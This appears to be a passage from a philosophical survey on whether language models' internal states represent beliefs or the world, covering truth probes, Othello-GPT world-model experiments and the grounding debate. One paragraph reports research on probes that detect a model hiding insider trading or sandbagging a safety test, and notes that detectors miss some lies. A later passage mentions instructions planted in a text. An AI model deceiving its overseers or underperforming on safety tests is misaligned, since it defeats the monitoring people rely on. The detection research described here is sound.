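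This is progress, but a direction that handles "not" doesn't necessarily handle everything else. Germans Savcisens and Tina Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that models also have a distinct signal for statements that are neither true nor false. A probe whose only labels are "true" and "false" will misclassify such statements.

### Four standards for belief

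Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four standards for calling an internal state belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** the state should usually match the facts on subjects where we would expect the model to be well informed.
- **Coherence:** it should respect logical relations, so that a claim and its denial don't both come out true.
- **Uniformity:** the same kind of state should work across subjects, from chemistry to geography.
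- **Use:** what the model does should depend on it.

The early probes were fairly accurate but did badly on coherence when statements contained "not". Bürger and colleagues improved coherence and uniformity for simple statements. *The Geometry of Truth*, by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023), provides evidence on use. They shifted activations along directions they had found with true and false statements, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The experiment comes close to Harding's test, but it changed how the models classified statements and did not trace a mistake the models made on their own back to a misrepresentation.

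Some of the highest probe scores from 2025 are for detecting deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on responses in which the model hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probes scored a random deceptive response above a random honest one 96 to 99.9 percent of the time. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary chats, they caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive responses. But *Liars' Bench* (2025), a collection of lies and honest answers from four models, showed that existing detectors consistently miss certain kinds of lie, especially those that a reader could not spot from the transcript.

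A deception probe also tests something other than belief, since it may respond to a situation in which people usually lie, whatever the model takes to be true. Jiang's warning about erasing a single direction also applies to tests of whether a model uses a truth direction.

### Representing that something is so, and believing it

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers points out that an ordinary probe finds a concept, such as *cat*, rather than a proposition, such as that the cat is on the mat. A model can represent cats, mats and being on something without representing which is on which. He discusses work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024), who combined several probes to recover whole propositions, such as that Greg lives in Italy, from a model's activations on a short text.

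A person can represent that it is raining without believing it, for example by wondering whether it is or hoping that it is. Philosophers call belief, hope and desire propositional attitudes. The role a state plays in thought and action, rather than its content, determines which attitude it is. Chalmers sees this as a general problem for probing, which relies on what activations correlate with rather than on their downstream effects, though researchers sometimes use interventions to check those effects. He also thinks probing suits belief-like attitudes better than others. Researchers can train a probe on sentences labeled true or false, but it isn't obvious how they would label a model's goals without already knowing those goals.

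Feng and colleagues' results show that a model can represent what a text says without answering accordingly. The researchers tested their probes on models whose answers conflicted with the text, for instance because of an instruction planted in it, and the probes often still recovered what the text said. On Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, there is less reason to call a state a belief if it doesn't guide the answer. The state may only record what the text says, so the model may not have known the right answer even though the probe recovered it.

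A story makes it easier to test the difference between representing something and believing it. Suppose a user asks a model to write about a tourist who visits the Eiffel Tower in Rome. To give the tourist lunch by the Tiber, the model has to represent the tower as being in Rome. If the user then asks how to get to the real tower and the model directs her to Paris, the state that guided the story was not functioning as a belief. A probe that finds "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" while the model writes the story may be accurate about what the model represents, but to learn what the model believes, researchers would also have to find the state that produces the directions to Paris and show that changing it changes the directions.

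## Does a network trained on Othello moves represent the board?

A model trained on Othello moves is a better case for comparing theories than one that writes stories about the Eiffel Tower, which could represent almost anything. Othello is simpler, because a short program can work out the exact position from the list of moves. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the middle. A player may place a disc on an empty square only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

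### A network that saw only moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models), to continue lists of Othello moves. A program generated its 20 million training games by picking legal moves at random. The network was never given a board or the rules. Its input encoded each of the 60 playable squares as an arbitrary token, so nothing marked C4 as a neighbour of C5.

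After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained copy. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. On sequences it had never seen, this copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02 percent of the time.

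They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified 1.7 percent of squares at the best layer, compared with 26.2 percent at the same layer of an untrained network. Even the untrained result is better than always guessing "empty", which is wrong 47 percent of the time, presumably because random weights preserve some information about the moves. Linear probes on the trained network had error rates above 20 percent at every layer.

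*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe with a hidden layer might itself be computing the board. The comparison with the untrained network partly addresses this concern, but the editing experiments are better evidence. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. They then compared the *N* legal moves on the altered board with the network's *N* most probable moves, counting an error for each illegal move on the network's list and each legal move missing from it.

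The edit reduced the average number of errors in the network's predictions, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. Since both lists have *N* moves, each illegal move displaces a legal one and counts as two errors, so illegal predictions fell from 1.34 to 0.06 per position. In another 1,000 cases, legal play could never produce the altered board, and the average still fell from 2.59 to 0.06 errors. A network that had only memorised how games tend to continue would have had no games to draw on for those boards.

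### "Mine" and "yours"

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) got linear probes to work on the same network by changing the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Their best linear probe classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 percent for linear probes trained on "black" and "white".

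A linear probe can fail to find a disc's colour even when the activations contain enough information to determine it. Let *m* be 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let *t* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black if *m* × *t* is 1 and white if it is −1. If the activations store *m* and *t* separately, a linear probe can read *m* directly, but to find the colour it can only use a sum such as *am* + *bt* + *c*. Its outputs for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2*c*, and so do its outputs for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). It therefore can't give positive outputs for both black cases and negative ones for both white cases. A probe with a hidden layer can, because it can compute the product.

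The new labels also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a single direction to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's.

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" and "yours" into colours, so the activations carry the same information under either description. But the rules depend only on whose disc is whose, and the network's later layers respond to that distinction, which is encoded in a form their ordinary weights can use. On an account based on use, this is a reason to take the content to be "a disc of the player to move", much as a driver's state might represent a wall as on her left rather than to the north. Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers risk "projecting our preconceptions"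 when they choose what to probe for.

Even the label "mine" could mean two things. It could refer to the discs of the player whose turn it is, or to black's discs on odd-numbered moves and white's on even-numbered ones. Nanda and colleagues used the second definition. The two differ after a player with no legal move has to pass, because the tokens don't record passes and white then plays the odd-numbered moves. Probing only positions after one pass would show which definition matches what the network encodes. It is probably the first, since the network would otherwise predict many illegal moves after a pass.

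### One board or many local rules?

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. Trained on all the random games, every model produced an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8 and 6.2 percent.

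Yuan and Søgaard also aligned the models' activations with one another and found similarities of up to 97 percent, which they consider stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes. This seems too generous, because the scores compare models with other models, not with a board. The scores also come from versions trained on only 20,000 games, which had not learned the rules well and made illegal moves 27 to 38 percent of the time on random games.

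*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 forum post by Jennifer Lin and colleagues, concludes that Othello-GPT probably works out the position using many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. One such rule might be that if a player has just taken A4 and already holds C4, an opposing disc on B4 flips. Lin and colleagues couldn't rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm. A reader replied that a collection of rules may be close to the best that this kind of network can do, because an eight-layer transformer has too few layers to update a board sixty times in a row.

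These findings count against the idea that the network contains a tidy simulation of Othello, but they don't show that it fails to represent the board position. Someone who works out the time from shadows, church bells and hunger still ends up with a belief about the time. Local rules do make the network more likely to get one corner of the board right and another wrong.

The games the network learned from also matter. Li and colleagues trained another version on about 140,000 games between human players, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17 percent of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who found that a network trained on such games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. When they replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of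 the resulting games were invalid. The case for a board representation is therefore much stronger for the network trained on random games.

Even that network may not always need the board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. As the board fills up, each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder rule may be enough. The network still used the board code at this stage, because editing it reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1 percent at move 58.

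### What the network learns next

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, argued that a network that has learned the structure of a game should easily learn new facts that depend on that structure. They randomly assigned 0 or 1 to Othello positions, briefly trained a network on 100 examples, and checked its outputs for other sequences of moves. They repeated this with 100 sets of examples. If the network relies on the position, two sequences that lead to the same position should get the same output, and sequences that lead to different positions should usually get different outputs in at least one repetition.

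They scored each network on both requirements, with 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative. A 12-layer transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating the same position alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. The same transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves had apparently not made the transformer rely more on the position when it learned something new. In the other four types of network they tested, the training raised the first score but lowered the second.

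Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping positions by their legal next moves. They found that a network's answers were more alike for two positions that had the same legal moves than for two that didn't. When they trained networks to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but still had the right legal moves.

These results are a good reason to be careful with the phrase "world model", but they don't refute the findings of the editing experiments. A network may compute the position in its middle layers and keep little more than the legal moves in its last ones, so brief retraining might make use of the legal moves before the position. Positions with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, so a network that relied on the discs might group them together. Researchers could check this by comparing only pairs of positions that differ in the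 same number of squares.

### The accounts side by side

A resemblance theory requires relations among the network's states that match relations among the squares, so a separate code for each square is not enough. Li and colleagues plotted the directions their probes used for different squares and found a rough grid, which was clearer in the trained network than in the untrained one. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats the code for "C4 is mine" as a combination of a part for the square C4 and a part for the owner, "mine". Neither result shows that the network uses distances between squares.

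The way neurons combine the codes is a better candidate. Cao and colleagues describe work by Singh and colleagues, who found neurons, mostly in layers 5 and 6, that detect whether a move would trap a line of discs. A neuron can do this only by responding to several squares in a line. The codes for squares in a line on the board would then feed the same neuron, and the network would be using the relation between those squares, as the rat uses the connections between its place cells.

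People can draw inferences from Othello-GPT only if they know which token stands for which square. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts this convention among the "bridge principles" that connect the network with the game. The convention matters to accounts in which representation depends on a user, but the network predicts moves equally well whether or not anyone knows it.

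| Account | Does Othello-GPT represent the position? | Reason | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited resemblance | Probably | Some neurons seem to combine the codes for squares in a line | Whether rewiring those neurons causes the mistakes that a rearranged board would |
| Tracking with functions | Yes, at least until late in the game | Training favoured legal predictions, and the match between codes and discs helps explain them | Whether correcting a wrong code fixes an illegal prediction that the network made on its own |
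| Exemplification | No | The activations don't refer to any property they have | An account of how a network could use its own state as a sample |
| User inference | Yes, for researchers with a probe | They can infer the position and predict the effects of an edit | How reliable these inferences are late in the game |
| Inferential role | Partly | What the code for one square does depends on the codes for others | Whether the same codes serve other tasks, such as counting discs |
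| Egan's gloss | Only as a gloss | The codes and the rules connecting them explain the predictions, and "board" relates them to the game | A complete mechanism whose parts don't depend on the researchers' interests |

The verdict for tracking rests largely on the edits, which also nearly meet Harding's criteria of use and misrepresentation. The change of labels is harder to interpret. Egan could say that researchers tried two descriptions and kept the more convenient one. A realist could answer that facts about the network determined which was more convenient, since linear probes for black and white failed regardless of how much anyone cared about colours. Egan can accept this as a fact about the vehicles, but she would then have to explain why the description that fits them best is also the one relevant to the rules.

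Vafa and colleagues provide a useful starting point for testing inferential role. They trained networks on new tasks, such as deciding whether black or white has more discs, and the networks that scored better on the earlier test generally did better. Othello-GPT stores discs as "mine" and "yours", so to say which colour has more, it would have to combine the count with whose turn it is. Asking whether the current player has more discs would be a fairer test.

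### A board, a position or a list of moves?

None of this shows that the network represents a physical board. A program generated its training games, so its states had no physical board to track. The games don't determine which token belongs to which corner. If we swap letters and numbers, so that C5 becomes E3, the starting position and the rules stay the same. Rotating the board 180 degrees or reflecting it in the other diagonal also changes nothing the network could detect. The games therefore fit four layouts of the tokens on a board, including the usual one, and only people's notation picks out one of them. Othello-GPT's states are at most about an abstract position, meaning which player's discs occupy which places. Whether a model trained on ordinary text can represent physical things is a separate question.

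The remaining alternative is that the activations represent the legal next moves rather than the board. Because the position determines the legal moves, the match with the position could be a by-product of the kind Williams warned about. Probes could recover the state of nearly every square, including squares that made no difference to the next move, so the activations carry information about more than the legal moves. The edits were meant to show that the network uses this information, but each edit changed the legal moves as well as the disc.

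Researchers could separate the two with a pair of edits. Suppose it is black's turn and the corner A1 is empty. B1 and A2 are white, C1 and A3 are black, and no other discs are nearby. Black can play A1, which traps B1 along the row and A2 along the column. If either white disc were black, A1 would still be legal because black could trap the other. If both were black, A1 would be illegal.

The original position and the two positions with one change have exactly the same legal moves. If later layers respond only to which moves are legal, editing the code for B1, the code for A2, or both should have no effect. If they respond to the discs, the network should stop predicting A1 after both edits, but not after either edit alone.

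That result would still be compatible with a narrower content, such as "a disc on A1 would trap something along the row". To rule this out, researchers could edit a disc in the middle of the board, which lies on a row, a column and two diagonals, and check whether the network's predicted legal moves change along all four lines as the rules require.

Networks that have learned more than one set of rules would allow another test. In *MetaOthello* (2026), Aviral Chawla and colleagues trained some transformers on a single version of Othello and others on a mixture of versions. If two versions allow different moves in the same position, researchers could copy the network's code for the discs from a game in one version into a game in the other. If the code represents the position, the network should predict the moves the second game's rules allow in that position. If it represents a list of legal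 moves, the network should predict the moves that were legal in the first game.

The hardest case is a disc that affects no legal move now but would affect some after a particular next move. Researchers could edit such a disc in the network's internal state, give the network that next move, and see what it predicts. If the predictions fit the edited board, the network was using a representation of more than the currently legal moves. If they don't, it may have recomputed the position from the list of moves.

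## Can a system trained only on text represent the world?

Othello-GPT's states are at most about an abstract board position. Language models learn from texts about coconuts, colours and capital cities, which exist whether or not anyone writes about them. A model trained only on text has had no direct contact with these things, so it is unclear whether its states can be about coconuts or only about the word "coconut".

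### An octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate desert islands and exchanging telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A super-intelligent octopus finds the cable and listens in. It knows no English, but it notices which signals occur in similar contexts and remembers a vast number of them. It then breaks the connection and starts answering A itself, with the kind of message B would have sent.

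When A mentions coconuts, A is referring to coconuts, but the octopus has no experience of coconuts and no way of connecting the signal with them. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what it means, however large the system becomes. Their argument updates one from 1990 by Stevan Harnad, who imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every word she looks up leads only to more Chinese. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes researchers as still deeply divided over whether language models understand what they read and write.

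Bender and Koller were asking about understanding, which requires more than representation, since brain cells represent edges without understanding them. Their argument also depends on how "meaning" is defined. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that their conclusion follows easily if meaning is a relation between language and something outside it, and if a system that deals only with language has no access to that relation. But on this definition, a translation program would work without meaning even if it interpreted every sentence using a rich model of the world that it had built from text.

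As Williams notes, the octopus example is most persuasive if we assume that only causal or informational contact with things can give a state content about them. One can accept this assumption but reply that the octopus does have such contact with coconuts, through A and B. One can also reject the assumption and argue that a system's states can be about things partly because the states and the things share a structure.

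### Learning about uranium from books

Harnad worried about programs that manipulate symbols according to rules. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) extend this worry to language models, which compute with vectors, or lists of numbers. Training gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar contexts. But a vector that relates only to other vectors may be as cut off from the world as a word that Harnad's dictionary defines only with other words. The vector grounding problem is whether a model's states can be about dogs or uranium independently of how people interpret them.

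Coelho Mollo and Millière separate this question from others that researchers also call "grounding", such as whether a system connects its words with sights and movements. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of their paper, sets two conditions from teleosemantics. A state must have an appropriate causal or informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

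They think language models meet the first condition indirectly. People write about the world because they see it and act in it, so the world affects what they write. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know about it only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium. A language model is connected to the world in the same way, through what people write.

Williams doubts that the chain is reliable enough, because people often use words when the things they refer to are absent, past or fictional. But what people write about coconuts, for example, still depends on what coconuts are like. If coconuts grew underground, texts about them would be different, and so would a model trained on those texts.

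One weakness of the comparison with uranium is that someone who reads about uranium has handled other metals and felt that some things are heavier than others, while a text-only model has no first-hand experience to build on. In a blog post titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that this complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from the biological case. In their 2023 paper of the same title, they argue that it affects how a model's states come to be about something, not whether they are about anything. That seems right if the chain of testimony is all that matters, which people who share Harnad's worry doubt.

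The second condition is harder for a model to meet. Predicting the next word gives it the function of getting words right, which doesn't depend directly on how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to chatbots' further training, in which people rate answers by standards that usually include truthfulness. Internal states that help the model give true answers survive this training because they carry information about the world, and a false answer counts as a failure by the training's standard. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that examples in a prompt can set a similar standard temporarily, for instance when a user gives the colour codes for several colour words and asks for the code for another.

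A reader of the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. This is the thermostat problem again, and Coelho Mollo and Millière can again reply that simple devices have simple contents. They don't claim that content requires a mind. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that the grounding problem remains unsolved because organisms achieve grounding by encountering a world that matters to them. That may describe well what living things have and language models lack, but it demands more than a state needs in order to be about something.

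*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the harder question of whether models could do just as well without any such connection to the world. If they could, their success would give us no reason to believe they have one.

### Colours, places and dates

The second reply to the octopus argument is that a model that has only read about colours may still arrange its states according to how similar the colours are, with red closer to orange than to green. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested this on BERT and two similar models. They gave the models text that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive, and compared the resulting activations with CIELAB, a three-coordinate system in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look. Similar colours tended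 to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant, and Abdou and colleagues thought a complete match unlikely because much besides perception influences how people use colour words. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023) revisited the question using more abstract or subjective colour language.

Researchers found similar correspondences for places and times. In 2021 Bastien Liétard and colleagues used the activations of several language models to predict the coordinates of cities and countries, and whether two countries share a border. Every model did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes on Llama 2 and Pythia models to read off where landmarks are and when events happened. Along certain directions, the activations for events were ordered by date,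 much as on a timeline.

These models are all old, but the same difficulty arises in interpreting results from newer ones. The proof behind Newman's objection shows that some correspondence is always easy to find, so any of these correspondences could in principle be a coincidence. That is hard to believe when a linear probe can read an ordinary map of the world from the activations. A more serious possibility is that the activations mirror patterns in word use, which in turn mirror the world.

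Suppose three towns, Ashby, Benton and Corley, lie in that order along a coast road. In a collection of local newspapers, Ashby and Benton appear together in 30 articles, Benton and Corley in 30, and Ashby and Corley in 10. A reader who has never seen a map could guess from these counts that Benton is in the middle. A model that stored only the counts would also have the towns in the right order, and a probe could find that order in its activations. But the model might be using the order only to predict which names appear together, and the match with the coast would then be a side effect.

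The article counts do not always match the distances on the map. If Ashby and Corley have a famous football rivalry, they may appear together in 60 articles even though they are the two towns furthest apart. A model that follows the counts should then place them close together, while one that follows the map should place them far apart. The counts and the map usually match, however, so a successful probe is evidence for both hypotheses.

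### Does the model use the arrangement?

Williams splits the requirement that a system exploit a correspondence into two conditions. The first, causal sensitivity, is that relations among the internal states must affect what the system does next. For example, differences in colour between neurons might happen to match something in the animal's surroundings, but they would represent nothing because nothing in a brain responds to them.

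Williams's main evidence for causal sensitivity is a 2024 study by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. They gave language models a prompt that named the capital of France as an example and then asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the model added a particular vector to its activation, which changed the answer it would have given from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector to activations for other prompts, a model that was about to name China tended to name Beijing instead, and one that was about to name Somalia tended to name Mogadishu.

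In many cases the vector left the model's answer unchanged but moved the right city up its ranking of possible next words. The researchers measured this by the reciprocal of the city's rank, so a move from tenth place to second raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5. In 37 percent of cases the vector had no effect. It failed less often on some other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense.

Even the successes have two possible explanations. The vector may act as a signal to name a capital, like the features for saying a capital in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with later layers looking up which one. In that case, how the states for countries are arranged relative to the states for capitals may not matter. Williams speculates that a model might instead work out the step from France to Paris and take the same step from Poland. For example, if France lies at (1, 2) and Paris at (4, 3), the step is (3,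 1). If Poland lies at (2, 5), the same step leads to (5, 6), where Warsaw should be.

A model that worked this way would be using a relation among its states. Researchers could test this by moving only the state for Paris in the example and seeing whether the answer about Poland changes. If the vector is just a signal to name a capital, a small move should have little effect on the answer.

### If Poland moved its capital

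Williams's second condition, success relevance, is that the system's success must depend on how well its internal structure matches the particular thing it is supposed to represent. Distances among a frog's brain states might by chance match distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used the distances among its own states, their match with the asteroids would play no part in how the frog catches flies.

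Success is harder to define for a language model than for a frog. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model trained before the move also outputs "Warsaw". That answer is wrong if the model's task is to name Poland's capital, but right if its task is to predict what people will write next. The model and its answer are the same in both cases, so we can't determine which task it has by examining them.

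Williams looks for the answer in training, which can stabilise outcomes much as Shea's processes do. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next word in its training texts, whether or not those texts are true. If a text gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, training on it makes "Sydney" a little more likely in that context. True continuations are often likely, but only their likelihood affects how the weights change. Williams therefore thinks that a model with no further training has the task of predicting text, and that "Warsaw" is still a success after the move.

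Many models go through a second stage of training, in which reviewers compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to adjust the language model. When reviewers reject an answer because it is false, its falsity is part of why the model becomes less likely to give it. Williams concludes that a model trained this way can have the task of answering truthfully. By that standard, "Warsaw" is a mistake after the move, even though the model has no way to detect the move.

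This is a good reason to treat the two kinds of model differently, but human feedback doesn't reward truth directly. Reviewers who hadn't heard about Kraków would have preferred "Warsaw". Feedback arguably gives a model the task of telling reviewers what they believe. This is another version of the distance problem, with the reviewers' opinions as a nearer link in the chain than the facts. Williams, and Coelho Mollo and Millière, could reply that reviewers usually have true beliefs about capitals because of what the capitals are, so the facts help explain which answers survived. The reply is convincing for capitals and for anything that reviewers look up, but much weaker for subjects on which most reviewers share the same mistake, because feedback would stabilise the mistake.

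A model's overall task also doesn't determine what its parts represent. A pre-trained model might represent countries' real capitals as a step towards predicting text. For example, to continue an essay by someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the correct capital, then adjust its answer away from the truth. Or it could go straight from "Australia" to "Sydney" because the words often occur together.

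### Bending the map

Williams proposes an experiment to find out which of these a model does. It requires pairs of words for which the facts and the statistics of text differ. Australia's capital is Canberra and Nigeria's is Abuja, but texts probably mention Australia more often with Sydney and Nigeria more often with Lagos. Researchers would adjust the activations at one layer so that the relations among them better match those between countries and their real capitals, and separately so that they better match the patterns of words. Strengthening the correspondence the model exploits should improve its performance more than strengthening the other, and weakening it should do more harm.

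The right measure of performance depends on how the model was trained. For a model that has only been pre-trained, the researchers should measure whether its predictions get closer to what people write in a wide range of contexts. For a model trained on human feedback, they should measure whether its answers become more accurate. If a purely pre-trained model predicted text better after a layer came closer to the real capitals, and improved less when the same layer came closer to the word patterns, that would be strong evidence that the model represents the capitals.

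The closest experiment Williams describes is by Yida Chen and colleagues (2023), who studied DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to estimate a city's latitude and longitude from a model's activations. When a text mentioned a city such as Tokyo, they pushed the activation towards or away from one that the probe would match to the city's real coordinates. Pushing it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing it closer helped only slightly. Chen and colleagues suggested that the models were already close to the best they could do.

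Chen and colleagues ran only half of Williams's test. They changed how well the activations matched real places, but did not compare this with how well the activations matched word patterns. Changing an activation to put Tokyo in the wrong place on the map could also damage what it stores about the words that usually appear near "Tokyo". Chen and colleagues also scored the answers by whether they were true. Neither model had received human feedback, so by Williams's argument they should have checked whether the answers were likely. Williams doesn't report that anyone has made the full comparison. The adjustment it requires seems possible, since Todd and colleagues made a similar one to Llama's activations, but it could easily have side effects, as theirs did.

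### Do models converge on one reality?

If many models independently arrived at the same arrangement, it might come from the world rather than from the habits of writers. This is the reasoning behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024).

Huh and colleagues' evidence comes from comparing kernels. A kernel is a table of how similar a network's activations are for each pair of inputs. Suppose one network gives "red" and "orange" a similarity of 0.9, "orange" and "green" 0.4, and "red" and "green" 0.2, while another gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Their activations may have nothing else in common, but the two tables agree on which colours are most and least alike. The same method can compare a text model given captions with an image model given the matching photographs. Huh and colleagues found that kernels agree more as models get larger and more capable, even when the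 models are trained on different kinds of data.

In 2023 Jiaang Li and colleagues compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 networks trained only on images, and learned linear mappings from one kind of activation to the other. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites results like this against the octopus argument, because such mappings let a researcher retrieve the right visual concept from a word's activation.

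Much of the agreement that Huh and colleagues reported disappeared when Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for accidental matches, which they proved have more opportunities to arise in larger models. Suppose a study compares every layer of one network with every layer of another and reports the best match. If the comparisons are independent and two unrelated layers look strikingly alike once in a thousand comparisons, two networks with five layers each have about a 2.5 percent chance of at least one such match in 25 comparisons, while two networks with fifty layers each have about a 92 percent chance in 2,500. The agreement that remained after the correction was more modest and local, and Gröger and colleagues called their alternative "Aristotelian".

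Landau and Keren object that matching similarities don't settle what any state is about, and this objection would stand even if the correction had changed nothing. Matching tables also don't show which activations are errors. Landau and Keren accept a weaker version of the hypothesis, that large models converge on a shared statistical description of whatever produced their data, which doesn't require the models to represent reality itself.

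Because an image model has no words to count, its agreement with a text model makes it less likely that the text model's arrangement is a coincidence or a quirk of English. But the agreement doesn't settle which of Williams's two hypotheses is right. If word patterns and photographs both mirror the world, a model that uses only word patterns will still agree with an image model. Some of the agreement may also come from people's shared interests, which influence both what they photograph and what they write about.

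### Pictures and robot arms

Many newer models take in images as well as text, but Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in their 2023 paper that this doesn't solve the problem. One of their examples is CLIP, a model trained to match photographs with captions by giving similar vectors to a photograph and its own caption, and different vectors to a photograph and any other caption. If a hiker posts a picture of a wolf with the caption "my neighbour's dog", training rewards CLIP for matching the two. CLIP has a more direct link to wolves than a text model has, but its training sets no standard by which that match is a mistake.

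They make the same point with an imaginary device, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime. A network could learn to predict the next moment of such recordings extremely well. Its data would contain far more about the world than any library, but the network would still be predicting records of other people's interactions with the world, as a language model does.

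Attaching a language model to a robot may not help the model represent the world either. In SayCan, a system from 2022, a language model turns a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps like finding the apple and picking it up, and other components move the robot. Because the language model wasn't trained on whether the robot succeeded, the robot's successes played no part in selecting the model's states. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's second condition, those successes therefore can't give the states content.

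The case is different when success in acting shapes a system's internal states. In a 2020 experiment by Felix Hill and colleagues, an agent explored a virtual room and received a sentence such as "This is a dax" whenever it looked at an unfamiliar object. The researchers then moved the objects, told the agent to pick up a dax, and rewarded it only if it picked up the right one. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that the agent's states for "dax" are about the object, though the object exists only in the virtual room. Like the robot that learned to reach its charger, the agent can be wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on what anyone wrote.

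In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière extend this to recent models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. These models learn jointly from images, language, and records of a robot's posture and movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that at least some of the models' states survive training because they help produce actions with the right results. Whether that is true of a particular model depends on how its developers trained it. If a model learned only to copy recorded movements, its standard would be what the demonstrator did, and it would be closer to the network trained on sensorigraph recordings. If its training also depended on results, such as whether a cup ended up on a shelf, the cup and the shelf would have helped select its states.

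Chatbots that can search the web or run programs make it harder to say which system has the content. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, and a chatbot looks up the capital and answers "Kraków", but would still have answered "Warsaw" without the search. The chatbot as a whole is up to date, although the model's weights are not. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether the content then belongs to the model, to the whole system or to a loop of searching and answering. On their account, the whole loop could plausibly be said to represent the capital if developers had trained the model to search before answering such questions and rewarded it when the final answer was true. The model's old association between Poland and Warsaw might then be only a part that the loop had learned to override.

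## When does an explanation represent a model's internal states?

A researcher's diagram of how a model got from Dallas to Austin is clearly meant to be about the model, whereas it is hard to say whether a pattern of activations is about Texas. Unlike the activations, the diagram has users, who drew it, chose its target and read it, so accounts of scientific models apply to it with little adjustment. It is less clear what makes the diagram a representation of the model's internal states, since it could be accurate only about the model's behaviour or about the method used to produce the diagram.

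### How researchers make explanations

Researchers call the stock of directions that a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary. The autoencoder approximates each activation *x* as a weighted sum,

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ,

where the *d*s are the directions in the dictionary and nearly all the weights *z* are zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for approximating *x* closely with few directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions on Gemma 2 2B, whose activations are lists of 2,304 numbers. In many of their tests, an autoencoder used about 160 directions at a time.

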